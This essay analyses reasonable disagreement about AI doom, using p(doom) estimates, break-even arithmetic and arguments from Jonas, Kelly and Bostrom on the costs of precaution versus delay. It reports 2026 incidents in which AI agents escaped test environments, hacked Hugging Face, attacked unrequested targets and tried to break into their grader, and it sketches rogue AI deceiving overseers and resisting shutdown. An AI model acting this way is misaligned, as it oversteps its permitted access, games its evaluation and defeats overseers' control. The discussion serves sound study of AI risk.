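# Reasonable Disagreement About AI Doom and the Argument From Asymmetric Costs of Error

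## What people disagree about when they disagree about AI doom

AI doom means that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's control over its own future. Informed people's estimates of its likelihood range from well under one percent to near certainty, and many people who build the technology fall in between. The asymmetry argument is meant to make this disagreement matter less. Its supporters say people should act as if the danger is real, even if they think it probably isn't, because needless precautions would waste some money and progress, while ignoring a real danger would mean losing everything. Critics answer that the losses from caution are far larger than its supporters admit, and that the same reasoning would justify guarding against almost anything.

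The fear is mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at virtually any mental task and can also act in the physical world. A system with aims its makers never intended might deceive its overseers, copy itself elsewhere and resist shutdown. A perfectly obedient system could also be dangerous if someone ordered it to create a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that many sceptics find rogue AI implausible and wrongly dismiss the whole danger as a result. He thinks the strongest sceptical reply is that humanity has mostly let innovation run and dealt with problems as they came up, as it did with the ozone hole, and that it will have powerful AI to help next time. Nielsen expects this approach to work for a while, but doubts that it will keep working if capabilities jump faster than institutions can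 adapt. In his view, experts disagree mostly because they sincerely start from different assumptions about such questions.

### What a p(doom) measures

A p(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability of AI doom. It means little unless the person says which outcome they mean, over what period, and what they assume everyone else will do in the meantime. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists some of the different questions people answer when they give a p(doom), including how likely AI is to kill us within five to ten years, how likely it is to do so within 80 to 200 years, and how likely we are to die soon after someone builds superintelligence, if anyone does. King thinks the confusion is bad enough that people worried about AI should drop the term.

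Suppose Ana and Ben hold the same beliefs about AI. Both see a 50 percent chance that governments and companies will restrain its development. They put the chance that AI takes permanent control this century at 40 percent without restraint and 4 percent with it. They think a takeover would have a one in four chance of killing everyone, and that half of this extinction risk falls within the next ten years. A journalist asks each of them for a p(doom). Ana takes the question to be about losing control this century without restraint, and says 40 percent. Ben takes it to be about everyone dying in the next decade, allowing for the chance of restraint. The overall chance of a takeover is (0.5 × 40) + (0.5 × 4) = 22 percent. A quarter of that is 5.5 percent, and half of that is 2.75 percent, so he says "about 3 percent". The journalist calls Ana an alarmist and Ben a sceptic, though they only interpreted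 the question differently.

Ben's figure of 3 percent is low partly because he expects restraint half the time. If he argued that 3 percent is too small to bother with restraint, he would undermine his own estimate, which would be 5 percent without restraint.

People can also give the same probability of doom and mean very different things. *Taboo p(doom)* describes one person who imagines machines taking humans apart for their atoms, and another who imagines a slow loss of influence in which nobody dies and everyone may live rather well, but humanity misses out on most of what the future could have held. Both count as AI doom on the definition above if the loss of control is permanent. This is a drawback of the definition, because a measure that prevents one future might do nothing to prevent the other.

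Estimates of AI risk in the news can be hard to compare. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes several. Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist and Nobel laureate, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20 percent. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend), puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Hinton's figure has no date and Amodei's has no definite outcome, so nobody can tell from these numbers alone which of the three is the most worried.

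### Expected value, and odds that nobody knows

Most arguments about how to act on a p(doom) rely on expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If a commuter leaves a $600 bicycle outside a station all year, in a town where thieves take one such bicycle in ten, her expected loss is 0.1 × $600 = $60. A better lock that costs $40 and cuts the chance of theft to 2 percent would reduce her expected loss to $12. That saves her $48 in expectation, so the lock is narrowly worth buying. In a safer town, where thieves take one bicycle in twenty and the lock cuts that to one in a hundred, it would save her only $24, so it wouldn't be worth the price.

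The commuter needed to know how much she stood to lose, how likely the loss was, how far the lock would lower that chance, and what the lock cost. People discussing AI doom often give the first two figures and say little about the last two. The essay *You don't have to be an AI doomer to support AI safety* values humanity's survival at no less than $1 quadrillion, multiplies that by 0.1 percent, and concludes that even someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand should be willing to pay $1 trillion to fight it. The multiplication is right, but $1 trillion is the value of removing the risk completely. On the same assumptions, a programme that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth $100 billion.

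The commuter also had a theft rate to work from. A casino knows the exact odds of its roulette wheel, and a life insurer has records of millions of deaths. Nobody has anything comparable for AI doom, which has never happened and could hardly happen often enough for anyone to compile a rate. Deep uncertainty is a situation in which people cannot agree on, or justify, probabilities for the outcomes. They can still name a number, but it may not be very informative. A commenter on King's essay illustrates this with a probability of 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. If those odds could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, they range from 1 to 90 up to 10 to 9, or from about 1 percent to a little over 50 percent. A precaution that makes sense at 50 percent could be a waste at 1 percent.

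Some opponents go further and call every p(doom) a made-up number. King answers that the same people accept everyday probabilities with no better foundation. He has a point, but everyday forecasts can be checked. If a friend says there's a 60 percent chance she'll come to a party, everyone finds out that night whether she came, and after enough parties they know how reliable her estimates are. Nobody builds up a track record like that for forecasting the end of the world. People also disagree about whether this makes AI doom a case of true deep uncertainty or just one where the estimates are rough.

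### What "pessimist" can mean

People use "pessimist", or the ruder "doomer", for someone who forecasts a bad outcome, for someone who favours precaution, and for someone who warns in public. Precaution here means any measure taken to lower the chance of AI doom, from safety research to a halt in development. People probably use one word for all three because the same person often does all three, but someone can easily do one without the others.

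You can favour precaution without forecasting disaster. *You don't have to be an AI doomer* puts the chance of AI dooming humanity in the next 15 years at 2.76 percent, which is optimistic by the standards of the field, and still favours safety measures. *Cutting AI Safety down to size* sets the threshold for seeking a pause in AI development at about a 5 percent chance of extinction or catastrophe. Suppose someone puts the chance of doom at 2 percent and believes that an international treaty limiting the most powerful systems would halve it. She may think that reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth some years of slower progress, and so want the treaty even though she is 98 percent confident that things would turn out all right without it.

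Someone can also expect what most people would call a disaster and still want no precautions. Another commenter under King's essay invents a man called Bob, who thinks it 95 percent likely that humanity will lose its power to AI and accepts this as a tradeoff. Asked for his p(doom), Bob says 5 percent, because he only counts futures in which the AI kills everyone. He and a worried person really disagree about how bad losing control would be, which his p(doom) doesn't show. A fatalist who thinks doom is certain and nothing will help also sees little reason for precautions, but is less happy about the outcome.

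Some people who expect the worst say little about it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). That is one man's account of private conversations, but colleagues who stayed at the company publicly backed his central claim. Other people warn loudly about AI without expecting doom. In *P(doom)* (2026), the software developer Armin Ronacher worries that the leading companies can't see what their own systems are doing, and worries even more about what AI is doing to people. He doesn't expect extinction, and he opposes the industry's plans to slow down. He would rather see the companies forced to release their models for anyone to run.

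The asymmetry argument is an argument for precaution. Someone can fully accept it without raising their p(doom), and showing that the forecasts are too pessimistic is not enough to refute it.

### The public quarrel of autumn 2026

Until recently, mostly people in the field discussed these disagreements. That began to change in the summer of 2026. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, recounts that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, its chief rival, announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems without permission. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, reported on 22 July OpenAI's disclosure that its models had hacked Hugging Face, an online repository of AI technology, during an evaluation. The systems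 involved were agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. A swarm of them attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that was grading their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Although the incident is well documented, informed people still disagree about how dangerous such systems are. Amodei thinks that within six to twelve months a similar swarm with greater abilities could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. Ronacher, looking at the same events, calls today's systems annoying and notes that people can turn them off once they find them.

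In early September, warnings came from inside AI companies. On the 6th, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the moment called for "extreme caution" and that he expected AI companies to slow down voluntarily (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI*, 2026). Two days later, Coxon announced his resignation on X, accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence. His post drew more than 110 million views. It might have been dismissed as one unhappy employee's complaint, but Hubinger replied that Coxon was right, that he himself put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, and that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, added that more senior employees tended to be more concerned.

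Within days, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the industry to slow down, because AI has begun to speed up the building of its successors and the Hugging Face incident showed what misaligned agents will do. He proposes outside evaluators working inside each company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. He does not propose a halt. He also says that the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, whereas an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed his call. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligence outright.

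Many people suspected the odds were marketing, because Anthropic was weeks from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, and a product that might end the world sounds powerful. But as Axios pointed out, leading figures in AI had been giving similar odds for years. Well before the quarrel, Nielsen had called explanations from self-interest too glib, since many of the worried have given up fortunes to work on safety and the sceptics want to stay alive as much as anyone. The audience, however, had changed. Within a laboratory, 10 percent can mean that someone has very little idea what will happen, but the public heard it as they would hear an aircraft maker's head of safety give one-in-ten odds of catastrophe for the next generation of planes. They wanted to know why anyone was still building the technology.

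Their reaction raises two questions. Does the difference in harm between a false alarm and a missed danger justify precaution even for people who think doom is unlikely, or who think nobody can estimate its probability? And can people who have seen the same evidence, and judge it about equally well, reasonably hold estimates as far apart as 1 percent and 90 percent?

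## The case that wrongly fearing doom is the cheaper mistake

Supporters put the asymmetry argument in many ways, but most versions rest on four premises:

1. A missed alarm, meaning a real danger that people failed to guard against, would cost a vast amount, and nobody could ever undo it.
2. A false alarm, meaning precautions against a catastrophe that was never coming, would cost a modest amount, and people could recover from it.
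3. The probability of AI doom is not negligible.
4. The precaution in question would lower that probability to some degree.

Supporters conclude that people should take the precaution. Precautions differ in cost and effectiveness, so supporters have to argue for each one separately. Someone might find the argument convincing for paying more safety researchers but not for a worldwide halt.

The possible outcomes fit in a small table, where "the danger is real" means AI would cause doom if nobody took the precaution.

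| | The danger is real | The danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| **People take the precaution** | They pay for it, and it may or may not save them | False alarm: they pay for nothing |
| **People do nothing** | Missed alarm: they lose everything | They lose nothing |

A precaution against a real danger can fail, and then people lose everything on top of what they gave up for the precaution. Quick versions of the argument often overlook this and treat the top left square of the table, where the danger is real and people take precautions, as safety. The table also leaves out probabilities, and without them the same reasoning would justify guarding against any imaginable disaster.

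### The break-even probability

Adding probabilities takes four quantities. Let p be the probability of doom if nobody takes the precaution, L the loss if doom happens, C the cost of the precaution, and r the fraction of the risk that it removes. People who do nothing face an expected loss of p × L. People who take the precaution pay C for certain and still face what is left of the risk, so their expected loss is C + p × (1 − r) × L. The precaution is worth taking when

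C + p × (1 − r) × L < p × L

Subtracting the remaining risk from both sides leaves C < p × r × L. The break-even probability, at which the precaution's expected benefit exactly equals its cost, is therefore

p* = C / (r × L)

The precaution is worth taking only for people whose p is above p*. For the commuter's bicycle lock, which removed four-fifths of the risk of theft, p* was 40 / (0.8 × 600), or about 8.3 percent, so the lock was worth buying in the first town but not in the safer one.

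The formula compares the precaution with doing nothing, but the real alternative may be to spend the money on something else. It also assumes that the precaution doesn't make matters worse. If a clumsy law drove AI research into secret laboratories and raised the risk, r would be negative, and no probability of doom could justify the law.

### How much there is to lose

L is enormous even if it covers only the people alive today. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains why he agreed to advise a new institute that wants mathematicians to work on AI safety. He says he is no expert on AI and doesn't know how worried he ought to be, but with so much at stake, he wants as many people as possible to think seriously about the question. He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent,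 the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million.

He must mean a tenth of a percentage point, since one thousandth of the world's population is a little over eight million people. In the formula's terms, p × r is 0.001. Someone with a p(doom) of 10 percent can accept the figure if they think mathematicians could remove a hundredth of the risk. Someone at 1 percent has to think they could remove a tenth of it, and someone at 0.05 percent can't reach eight million even if mathematicians remove the risk completely. The eight million is also an expected value, and in 999 cases out of 1,000 the work would make no difference to whether anyone survived. That is no objection if expected value is the right guide, but it makes the work very different from a vaccine that reliably saves eight million people.

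The philosopher Nick Bostrom also counts everyone who might live later. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life from Earth, or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for a good future. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he supposes that the Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years. If each lived for a century, that would be 10 million billion lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives in expectation.

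Bostrom's L is more than a million times the one Gowers uses, so every break-even probability shrinks by the same factor. Almost any precaution that works at all starts to look worthwhile, and critics see a resemblance to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward outweighs any odds. Many people also reject the larger number because they think a person who never comes into existence has lost nothing, so they would count only the eight billion deaths.

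Anyone who does count future people has to count them on both sides. If a mistaken precaution deprived all later generations of something valuable, C would grow along with L. Bostrom partly answered this in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he argued that delay takes very little from the distant future. If the future would last a billion years, a one percent chance of losing it is as bad as starting it ten million years late, so a pause of ten or even a hundred years is trivial by comparison. But this argument only works if the pause ends. A permanent ban might deprive future people of a great deal, so for someone who shares Bostrom's view, it matters much more that a false alarm can be reversed than that it does little harm in the meantime.

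### Refusing to stake everything

The philosopher Hans Jonas reached a similar conclusion without adding up lives. In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1973) was writing about ecological damage, genetic engineering and drugs that control behaviour. He argues that older systems of ethics could leave the distant future to fate because nobody's actions reached that far. Modern technology, in his view, has cumulative and irreversible effects that put people in situations where past experience is no help. He concludes that "ignorance of the ultimate implications becomes itself a reason for responsible restraint", because our power to act has outgrown our ability to foresee what our actions will do.

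Jonas would treat our ignorance of what AI will do as a reason to hold it back, though people who point to that ignorance often mean that there's no case for doing so. He proposes a new moral rule, that people should not endanger the conditions for humanity to continue indefinitely on Earth. He admits that someone can break this rule without contradicting themselves, since preferring the present to the future isn't illogical. He also thinks that humanity ought to continue even if unhappiness persistently outweighed happiness, whereas Bostrom thinks the loss is so great because the future could be good. A person who expected the future to be mostly miserable would have to reduce Bostrom's L, perhaps below zero, but Jonas's duty would still apply to them in full.

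Six years later, in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Jonas argued that bad prognoses should take priority over good ones. He wrote that the existence of humanity as a whole must never become "a stake in the hazards of action" (quoted in *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, Claremont Review of Books). According to the review, he was arguing against people who would improve the human condition whatever the consequences, as if it were too wretched to leave alone. Scholars generally credit the book with laying the foundations of the precautionary principle, although Jonas never uses the term (Dinneen 2014, *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*). In its usual form, the principle is that a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying protection against serious harm.

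Jonas's "never" is stricter than the break-even formula, but people can apply it without knowing p, r or C, which appeals to those who think every p(doom) is a guess. The rule helps less when both courses of action put humanity at stake. Suppose a government believes that superintelligence might kill everyone, but also that humanity might not survive the next pandemic without it. The rule forbids both building superintelligence and going without it, yet the government has to do one or the other.

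Some people who worry about AI defend a similar refusal with a rule from gambling. In 1956 John Kelly, an engineer at Bell Labs, worked out how much of her money a gambler should bet when the odds favour her and she can keep playing. Suppose she starts with $100 and can bet at even money on a coin toss that she wins 75 percent of the time. If she stakes everything on each of ten tosses, she ends up with about $5,770 on average, which is the highest average any way of betting can give her. But she has only a 1 in 18 chance of winning every toss and finishing with $102,400, and otherwise she finishes with nothing. For even-money bets, Kelly's rule is to stake a fraction equal to twice the chance of winning minus one, which here is half of what she has each time. She then never goes broke, and slightly more than half the time she finishes with $640 or more.

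People who apply this argument to AI often favor technology in general. They think humanity was right to take risks on petrol and new medicines, some of which did great harm, because it could recover from each failure and try again. Humanity might never recover from a failure with superintelligence, so they would refuse to take that risk even if the odds were good.

The comparison has two problems. First, Kelly's rule assumes a strong aversion to ruin, so it can't be used to prove that such an aversion is rational. The rule maximises expected value only for someone who gets the same benefit from each doubling of her money, however rich she already is. Someone who values every extra dollar equally should stake everything on every toss. Second, losing everything is infinitely bad for someone who values money in the way the rule assumes. Applied strictly, the rule therefore forbids any bet with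 any chance of total ruin, even one in a billion. To make the rule usable, somebody has to decide which chances are small enough to ignore, and then the size of p matters after all.

Critics also point out that AI development is a series of decisions rather than a single coin toss. Companies can build one system and see how it behaves before deciding about the next, much as Kelly would have advised. This is a good reply for systems whose failures people can survive, such as the agents that broke into Hugging Face. It fails if nobody would survive the failure of some future system, unless its makers can identify that system beforehand.

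### How likely is likely enough?

Some supporters of precaution think even a small chance of disaster is enough to justify it. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is for readers who don't think AI safety is even worth discussing. It starts from the claim that humanity will build superintelligence sooner or later, and that nobody can reasonably put the chance of this happening within five years below 1 percent. It adds that nobody can be confident humanity would survive for long afterwards. The post concludes that a 1 percent chance, within a decade, of a technology we might not survive is a credible near-term risk, and that people should urgently investigate such risks and take precautions. It doesn't specify which precautions.

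The 1 percent in this argument is the chance that the technology arrives, not p(doom). Someone who thinks superintelligence, once built, would have a one in five chance of ending in doom should multiply the two to get a p(doom) of 0.2 percent. That is high enough to justify some precautions but far too low to justify others.

Many published estimates are much higher. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Hinton saying in 2024 that he thought the risk was more than 50 percent, well above the figure he has given elsewhere. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was phrased. Critics say the survey's wording encouraged alarm, but a sceptic who divided a 10 percent estimate by ten would still be left with 1 percent.

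For this reason some people think the exact number hardly matters. In a 2026 lecture in Toronto, Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center, refused to give one and told the audience that catastrophe was credible enough to prepare for whether they put its chance at 5, 50 or 90 percent. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, reports the lecture and adds that the odds should determine how much we spend but not which direction we take. This makes sense when the amount of spending can vary. A government that thinks doom unlikely can fund ten research groups, and a more worried one can fund a hundred. But a treaty that halts the training of large models either comes into force or doesn't. If its break-even probability is 20 percent, someone at 5 percent should oppose it and someone at 50 percent should support it.

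Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, wants a pause. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone at about 50 percent. He doesn't claim to be precise. He gives that figure because several of the most basic debates about AI remain open, and he doesn't expect anyone to settle them until it is too late to change course. He thinks that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome, so they will have to act while they still disagree.

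Irving's point about timing strengthens the asymmetry argument. If the decisive evidence about AI would arrive only with the catastrophe, people who wait for it are in effect choosing to run the risk. In many other disputes, waiting for better evidence is reasonable because a mistake made in the meantime is small or reversible. But the point about timing doesn't by itself show that people should pause. If someone says 50 percent mainly because so little is known, another person who feels equally ignorant could say 10 percent. Whether that difference matters depends on what would be lost by pausing and how well a pause would work.

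### Safety research, the cheap case

Suppose governments spend an extra $10 billion on safety research, and this removes 1 percent of the risk of AI doom. Both numbers are invented for illustration. If humanity's survival is worth $1 quadrillion, the figure from *You don't have to be an AI doomer to support AI safety*, the break-even probability is

$10 billion / (0.01 × $1 quadrillion) = 0.1 percent

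Nearly everyone in the public debate would put p(doom) above 0.1 percent, so by these numbers nearly all of them should support the research. If it went over budget and cost $20 billion, the break-even probability would be 0.2 percent, and few people would change their minds.

They might well change their minds about r, the share of the risk that research would remove. Nobody knows whether $10 billion of research would remove 1 percent of the risk or 0.01 percent. At 0.01 percent, the break-even probability rises to 10 percent, and if the research achieves nothing, it isn't worth the money at any probability. A commenter on *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* makes this objection. He writes that even if superintelligence has a 1 percent chance of arriving within a decade, nobody can research a technology that doesn't exist, and most of what people call safety research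 has no measurable effect on the risk. He adds that AI companies, universities and some governments already take the danger seriously.

The Hugging Face incident weakens his objection a little because it gave researchers real misbehaving agents to study, although what they learn may not carry over to a far more capable system. But research doesn't make anyone safer by itself. Henry quotes Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind on interpretability, the attempt to read what a model is computing from its internal workings. Nanda is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, but thinks that a failure to find any "tells us little". Such research lowers the risk if it reveals a problem and the company then changes its plans. If the company would carry on anyway, r is close to zero however good the science is.

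The $10 billion could instead have funded a health programme. If that programme saved one life for every $5,000, it would save two million people, and the research would have to save at least that many in expectation to be the better choice. Removing 1 percent of a risk to 8.2 billion people would save that many only if p is at least 2.4 percent, which is 24 times the earlier break-even probability for the same research. The research is still fairly cheap by this standard, but someone who puts p(doom) at 1 percent should prefer the health programme unless they also count future generations.

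### A halt, the expensive case

Suppose an international agreement halts the development of more capable AI for ten years, costs the world $20 trillion in lost growth, and halves the risk. The break-even probability is then 4 percent, or 20 percent if the lost growth is $100 trillion. The table compares both versions of the agreement with the research programme. The costs and effects are still invented, and humanity's survival is still valued at $1 quadrillion.

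| Precaution | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | $10 billion | 1% | 0.1% |
| Safety research that achieves little | $10 billion | 0.01% | 10% |
| Ten-year halt | $20 trillion | 50% | 4% |
| Ten-year halt with larger losses | $100 trillion | 50% | 20% |

The premise that doom is "not negligible" is no longer enough when the proposal is a halt. A person at 1 percent and a person at 50 percent can agree about everything else in the table and still disagree about whether to halt. If Irving is right about the odds and a halt would remove half of the risk, it would be worth up to $250 trillion, or roughly two years of the world's economic output. At 1 percent, it would be worth $5 trillion.

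The premise that a false alarm does little harm is also questionable. Ten years of lost growth is a lot of money, and the table leaves out people who might die because a delay held up new medicines. A supporter can answer that growth would resume when the halt ended, while lives and knowledge lost to superintelligence would never come back. But people who died because of the delay wouldn't come back either, so humanity as a whole could recover from a false alarm, though not everyone in it would.

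So the premises the argument needs depend on how much a measure would require people to give up. If the sacrifice is small, even a low p(doom) can justify it, and the main question is whether the measure works. For measures that demand more, people also need to agree roughly on the odds of doom and on how much would be lost. A supporter who has a low p(doom) and still wants a halt will probably have to count the interests of future generations, as Bostrom does, and persuade others to do the same.

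### Acting on a danger without believing in it

Someone can accept the asymmetry argument without raising their p(doom), because in the formula a bigger loss lowers the break-even probability but doesn't change p. Suppose a kitchen smoke alarm goes off fifty times because of burnt toast for every time it goes off because of a fire. Whenever it sounds, the chance of a fire is about 2 percent. Checking the kitchen takes a minute, so a sensible person checks every time, even though they expect to find burnt toast.

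When a danger is frightening, it's easy to slip from "we can't rule this out, and it would be terrible" to "this is probably going to happen". Someone whose evidence supports a p(doom) of 2 percent might say 10 percent because the outcome is so awful. If she then uses 10 percent to decide whether a halt is worthwhile, she has counted the awfulness twice, once in p and once in L. The $20 trillion halt breaks even at a probability of 4 percent, so this mistake would make it seem worthwhile when her evidence implies it isn't.

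Jonas can seem to encourage the mistake. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, he says that the fate of people in the distant future doesn't naturally frighten us, so we have a duty to seek out the fear "by an effort of reason and imagination". *Toward a "strong" normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle* (Ferguson, 2025) examines this passage. Seeking out fear is a reasonable way to take L seriously, since most people find it hard to feel any difference between a million deaths and eight billion, but it would be a poor way to estimate p. Jonas seems to have had action in mind, though. "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming", he writes in another line that the Claremont Review of Books quotes, and he adds that it would be very unjust to mock the alarmists later because things had turned out well.

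He is right that a successful warning can look foolish afterwards. If governments restrain AI and nothing terrible happens, the restraint may have saved everyone or wasted money, and it could be hard to tell which. But the same uncertainty protects alarmists who were wrong, because they can credit every quiet year to the precautions. A supporter who wants to persuade sceptics to keep paying would do well to say beforehand what the precautions should achieve and what evidence would show that they had failed.

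## The case that caution is itself costly

Critics of the asymmetry argument often attack its premise that a false alarm does little harm. If AI would have cured diseases, holding it back needlessly would cause deaths, though nobody could identify the victims. A slowdown could also keep people poor for longer, and hasty rules could leave AI in the hands of a few large companies or a government. Leaving these losses out of C, the cost of the precaution in the break-even formula, makes almost every precaution look worthwhile.

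Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI, did much to popularise this objection. In June 2023 he published *Why AI Will Save the World*, in which he called AI quite possibly the best thing civilisation has ever created (Shin, 2023). In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that October, he wrote that slowing AI down would lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented were a form of murder. Few people would accept that standard, since it would also make a government that underfunds medical research a murderer. But anyone who counts the lives that precautions might save also has to count the deaths they might cause.

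Andrew Ng co-founded the research group Google Brain and now runs several AI businesses. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng (2026) argues that exaggerated fear of nuclear power held back reactor construction, and that millions of people died early from the air pollution of other energy sources. He worries that fear of AI will similarly harm people who would benefit from faster progress.

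His nuclear power example shows well how a false alarm can kill people without anyone noticing, since a death from coal smoke looks like any other death from lung disease. It's weaker as an argument against caution about AI, because no reactor accident could have killed everyone. Suppose that holding AI back caused five million deaths. Someone who thought that holding it back also lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.06 percentage points would still expect it to save more people than it killed.

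### Deaths while people wait

About 60 million people die each year. If AI would have prevented every one of those deaths, a precaution that delays it by a year costs 60 million lives. Extinction would cost about 8 billion, so the delay breaks even when it lowers the chance of extinction by

60 million / 8 billion = 0.75 percentage points

If AI would have prevented only a tenth of the deaths, the delay loses 6 million lives, and it must reduce the risk by 0.075 percentage points to save as many in expectation. How hard that is depends on how high the risk was to begin with.

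| Chance of extinction without the delay | Share of the risk a one-year delay must remove, if AI would prevent every death | The same, if AI would prevent a tenth of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| 10% | 7.5% | 0.75% |
| 1% | 75% | 7.5% |
| 0.5% | Impossible | 15% |

Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent could reasonably believe that an extra year of safety work would remove 7.5 percent of it, but someone who puts it at 1 percent would have to believe that the year could remove three quarters of it. Longer delays must remove more of the risk to be justified. The ten-year halt in the earlier example, which halved the risk and cost $20 trillion, broke even at a p(doom) of 4 percent. If AI would have prevented every death, the same halt also results in 600 million deaths, and counting only lives, it breaks even at 15 percent.

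Supporters of precaution reply that most delayed benefits are not lost, because the cures still arrive and everyone who lives afterwards has them. This is true, but the calculation already accounts for it by counting only one year of deaths against the delay. For a permanent ban, it would have to count every death that AI would ever have prevented.

New medicines take years to test and distribute, so a short delay to AI would cause hardly any extra deaths at first. This is another common reply, but it matters less than it seems to, because the extra deaths would eventually add up to the same number as if cures reached everyone immediately. If a cure needs ten years to reach everyone, a one-year delay makes it a year late at every stage. Ordinary medicine could reduce the toll, though. If researchers without more powerful AI would have found a cure before the AI-developed one reached patients,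 the delay causes no extra deaths from that disease. The fraction in the arithmetic should therefore include only deaths that nothing but more powerful AI could prevent, and nobody knows whether that is closer to a tenth or to all of them.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones gives a reason to expect AI's dangers to arrive before most of its cures. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that people today have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as people had in the 1970s, but aren't 100 million times as productive. Human work still limits what the computers can achieve, and he expects such "weak links" to slow AI's benefits too. But an attacker may need to break only one link. An AI that is superhuman at writing software could help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before AI has automated the rest of the work in medicine.

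### Years of life and people not yet born

Counting deaths gives a child and a 90-year-old the same weight. Suppose we count years of life instead, and assume that AI medicine would give each person it saves ten more years and that extinction would take 40 years from the average person. A year's delay would then mean 600 million lost years of life, and extinction would mean 320 billion, so the break-even reduction in risk falls from 0.75 to about 0.19 percentage points.

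If AI would stop people ageing, the figure goes back up. A 90-year-old who dies the day before the cure arrives would lose as many years as a child would, perhaps centuries. Extinction would take the same centuries from everyone else, so the ratio returns to 60 million to 8 billion. People who expect AI to stop ageing therefore have more reason to object to a delay than people who expect only better cancer drugs.

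If we count future generations, using Bostrom's figure of 10 million billion lives, a delay that leads to 60 million deaths would break even by lowering the risk by less than a millionth of a percentage point. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, think a democracy shouldn't act on such reasoning, because it would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They argue that governments should still spend much more on preventing catastrophes, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports it.

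### Bostrom's risky surgery

Bostrom has since worked out what follows if only people alive now count. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The surgery might kill her, but the disease certainly will if she does nothing. Without superintelligence, he writes, 170,000 people die every day.

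He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. He assumes that a successful launch would permanently give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, people can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 years with superintelligence and 40 without it. Launching gives them more expected years whenever x is below about 97 percent. Even if superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, launching would give them more expected years at any risk below 33 percent.

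Hardly anyone proposes to launch a superintelligence this afternoon, and most people who want a pause would accept superintelligence eventually. Bostrom therefore adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk by a fixed fraction each year. Let p be the current risk, s the rate at which safety work shrinks it, d the yearly death rate before launch and a the rate after a successful one. Waiting lowers the chance of catastrophe by s × p a year, but a fraction d of the population dies each year before the launch. Those deaths count for less if the launch would probably have killed the same people, so their cost is d × (1 − p). Subtracting a small amount, a, allows for the time people live while they wait. It's best to stop waiting when

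s × p = d × (1 − p) − a

which means launching once the risk has fallen to

p = (d − a) / (d + s)

Bostrom sets d at 0.025, or one in 40, and a at about 0.0007. If safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, s is about 0.105 and the best time to launch is when the risk falls to 19 percent. The table gives the waiting times from his formula for several starting points.

| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
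|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Wait 7 months |
| 20% | Launch at once | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch at once | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 80% | Wait 14 years | Wait 14 years | Wait 4.6 years |
| **Launch when the risk reaches** | **69%** | **19%** | **3.4%** |

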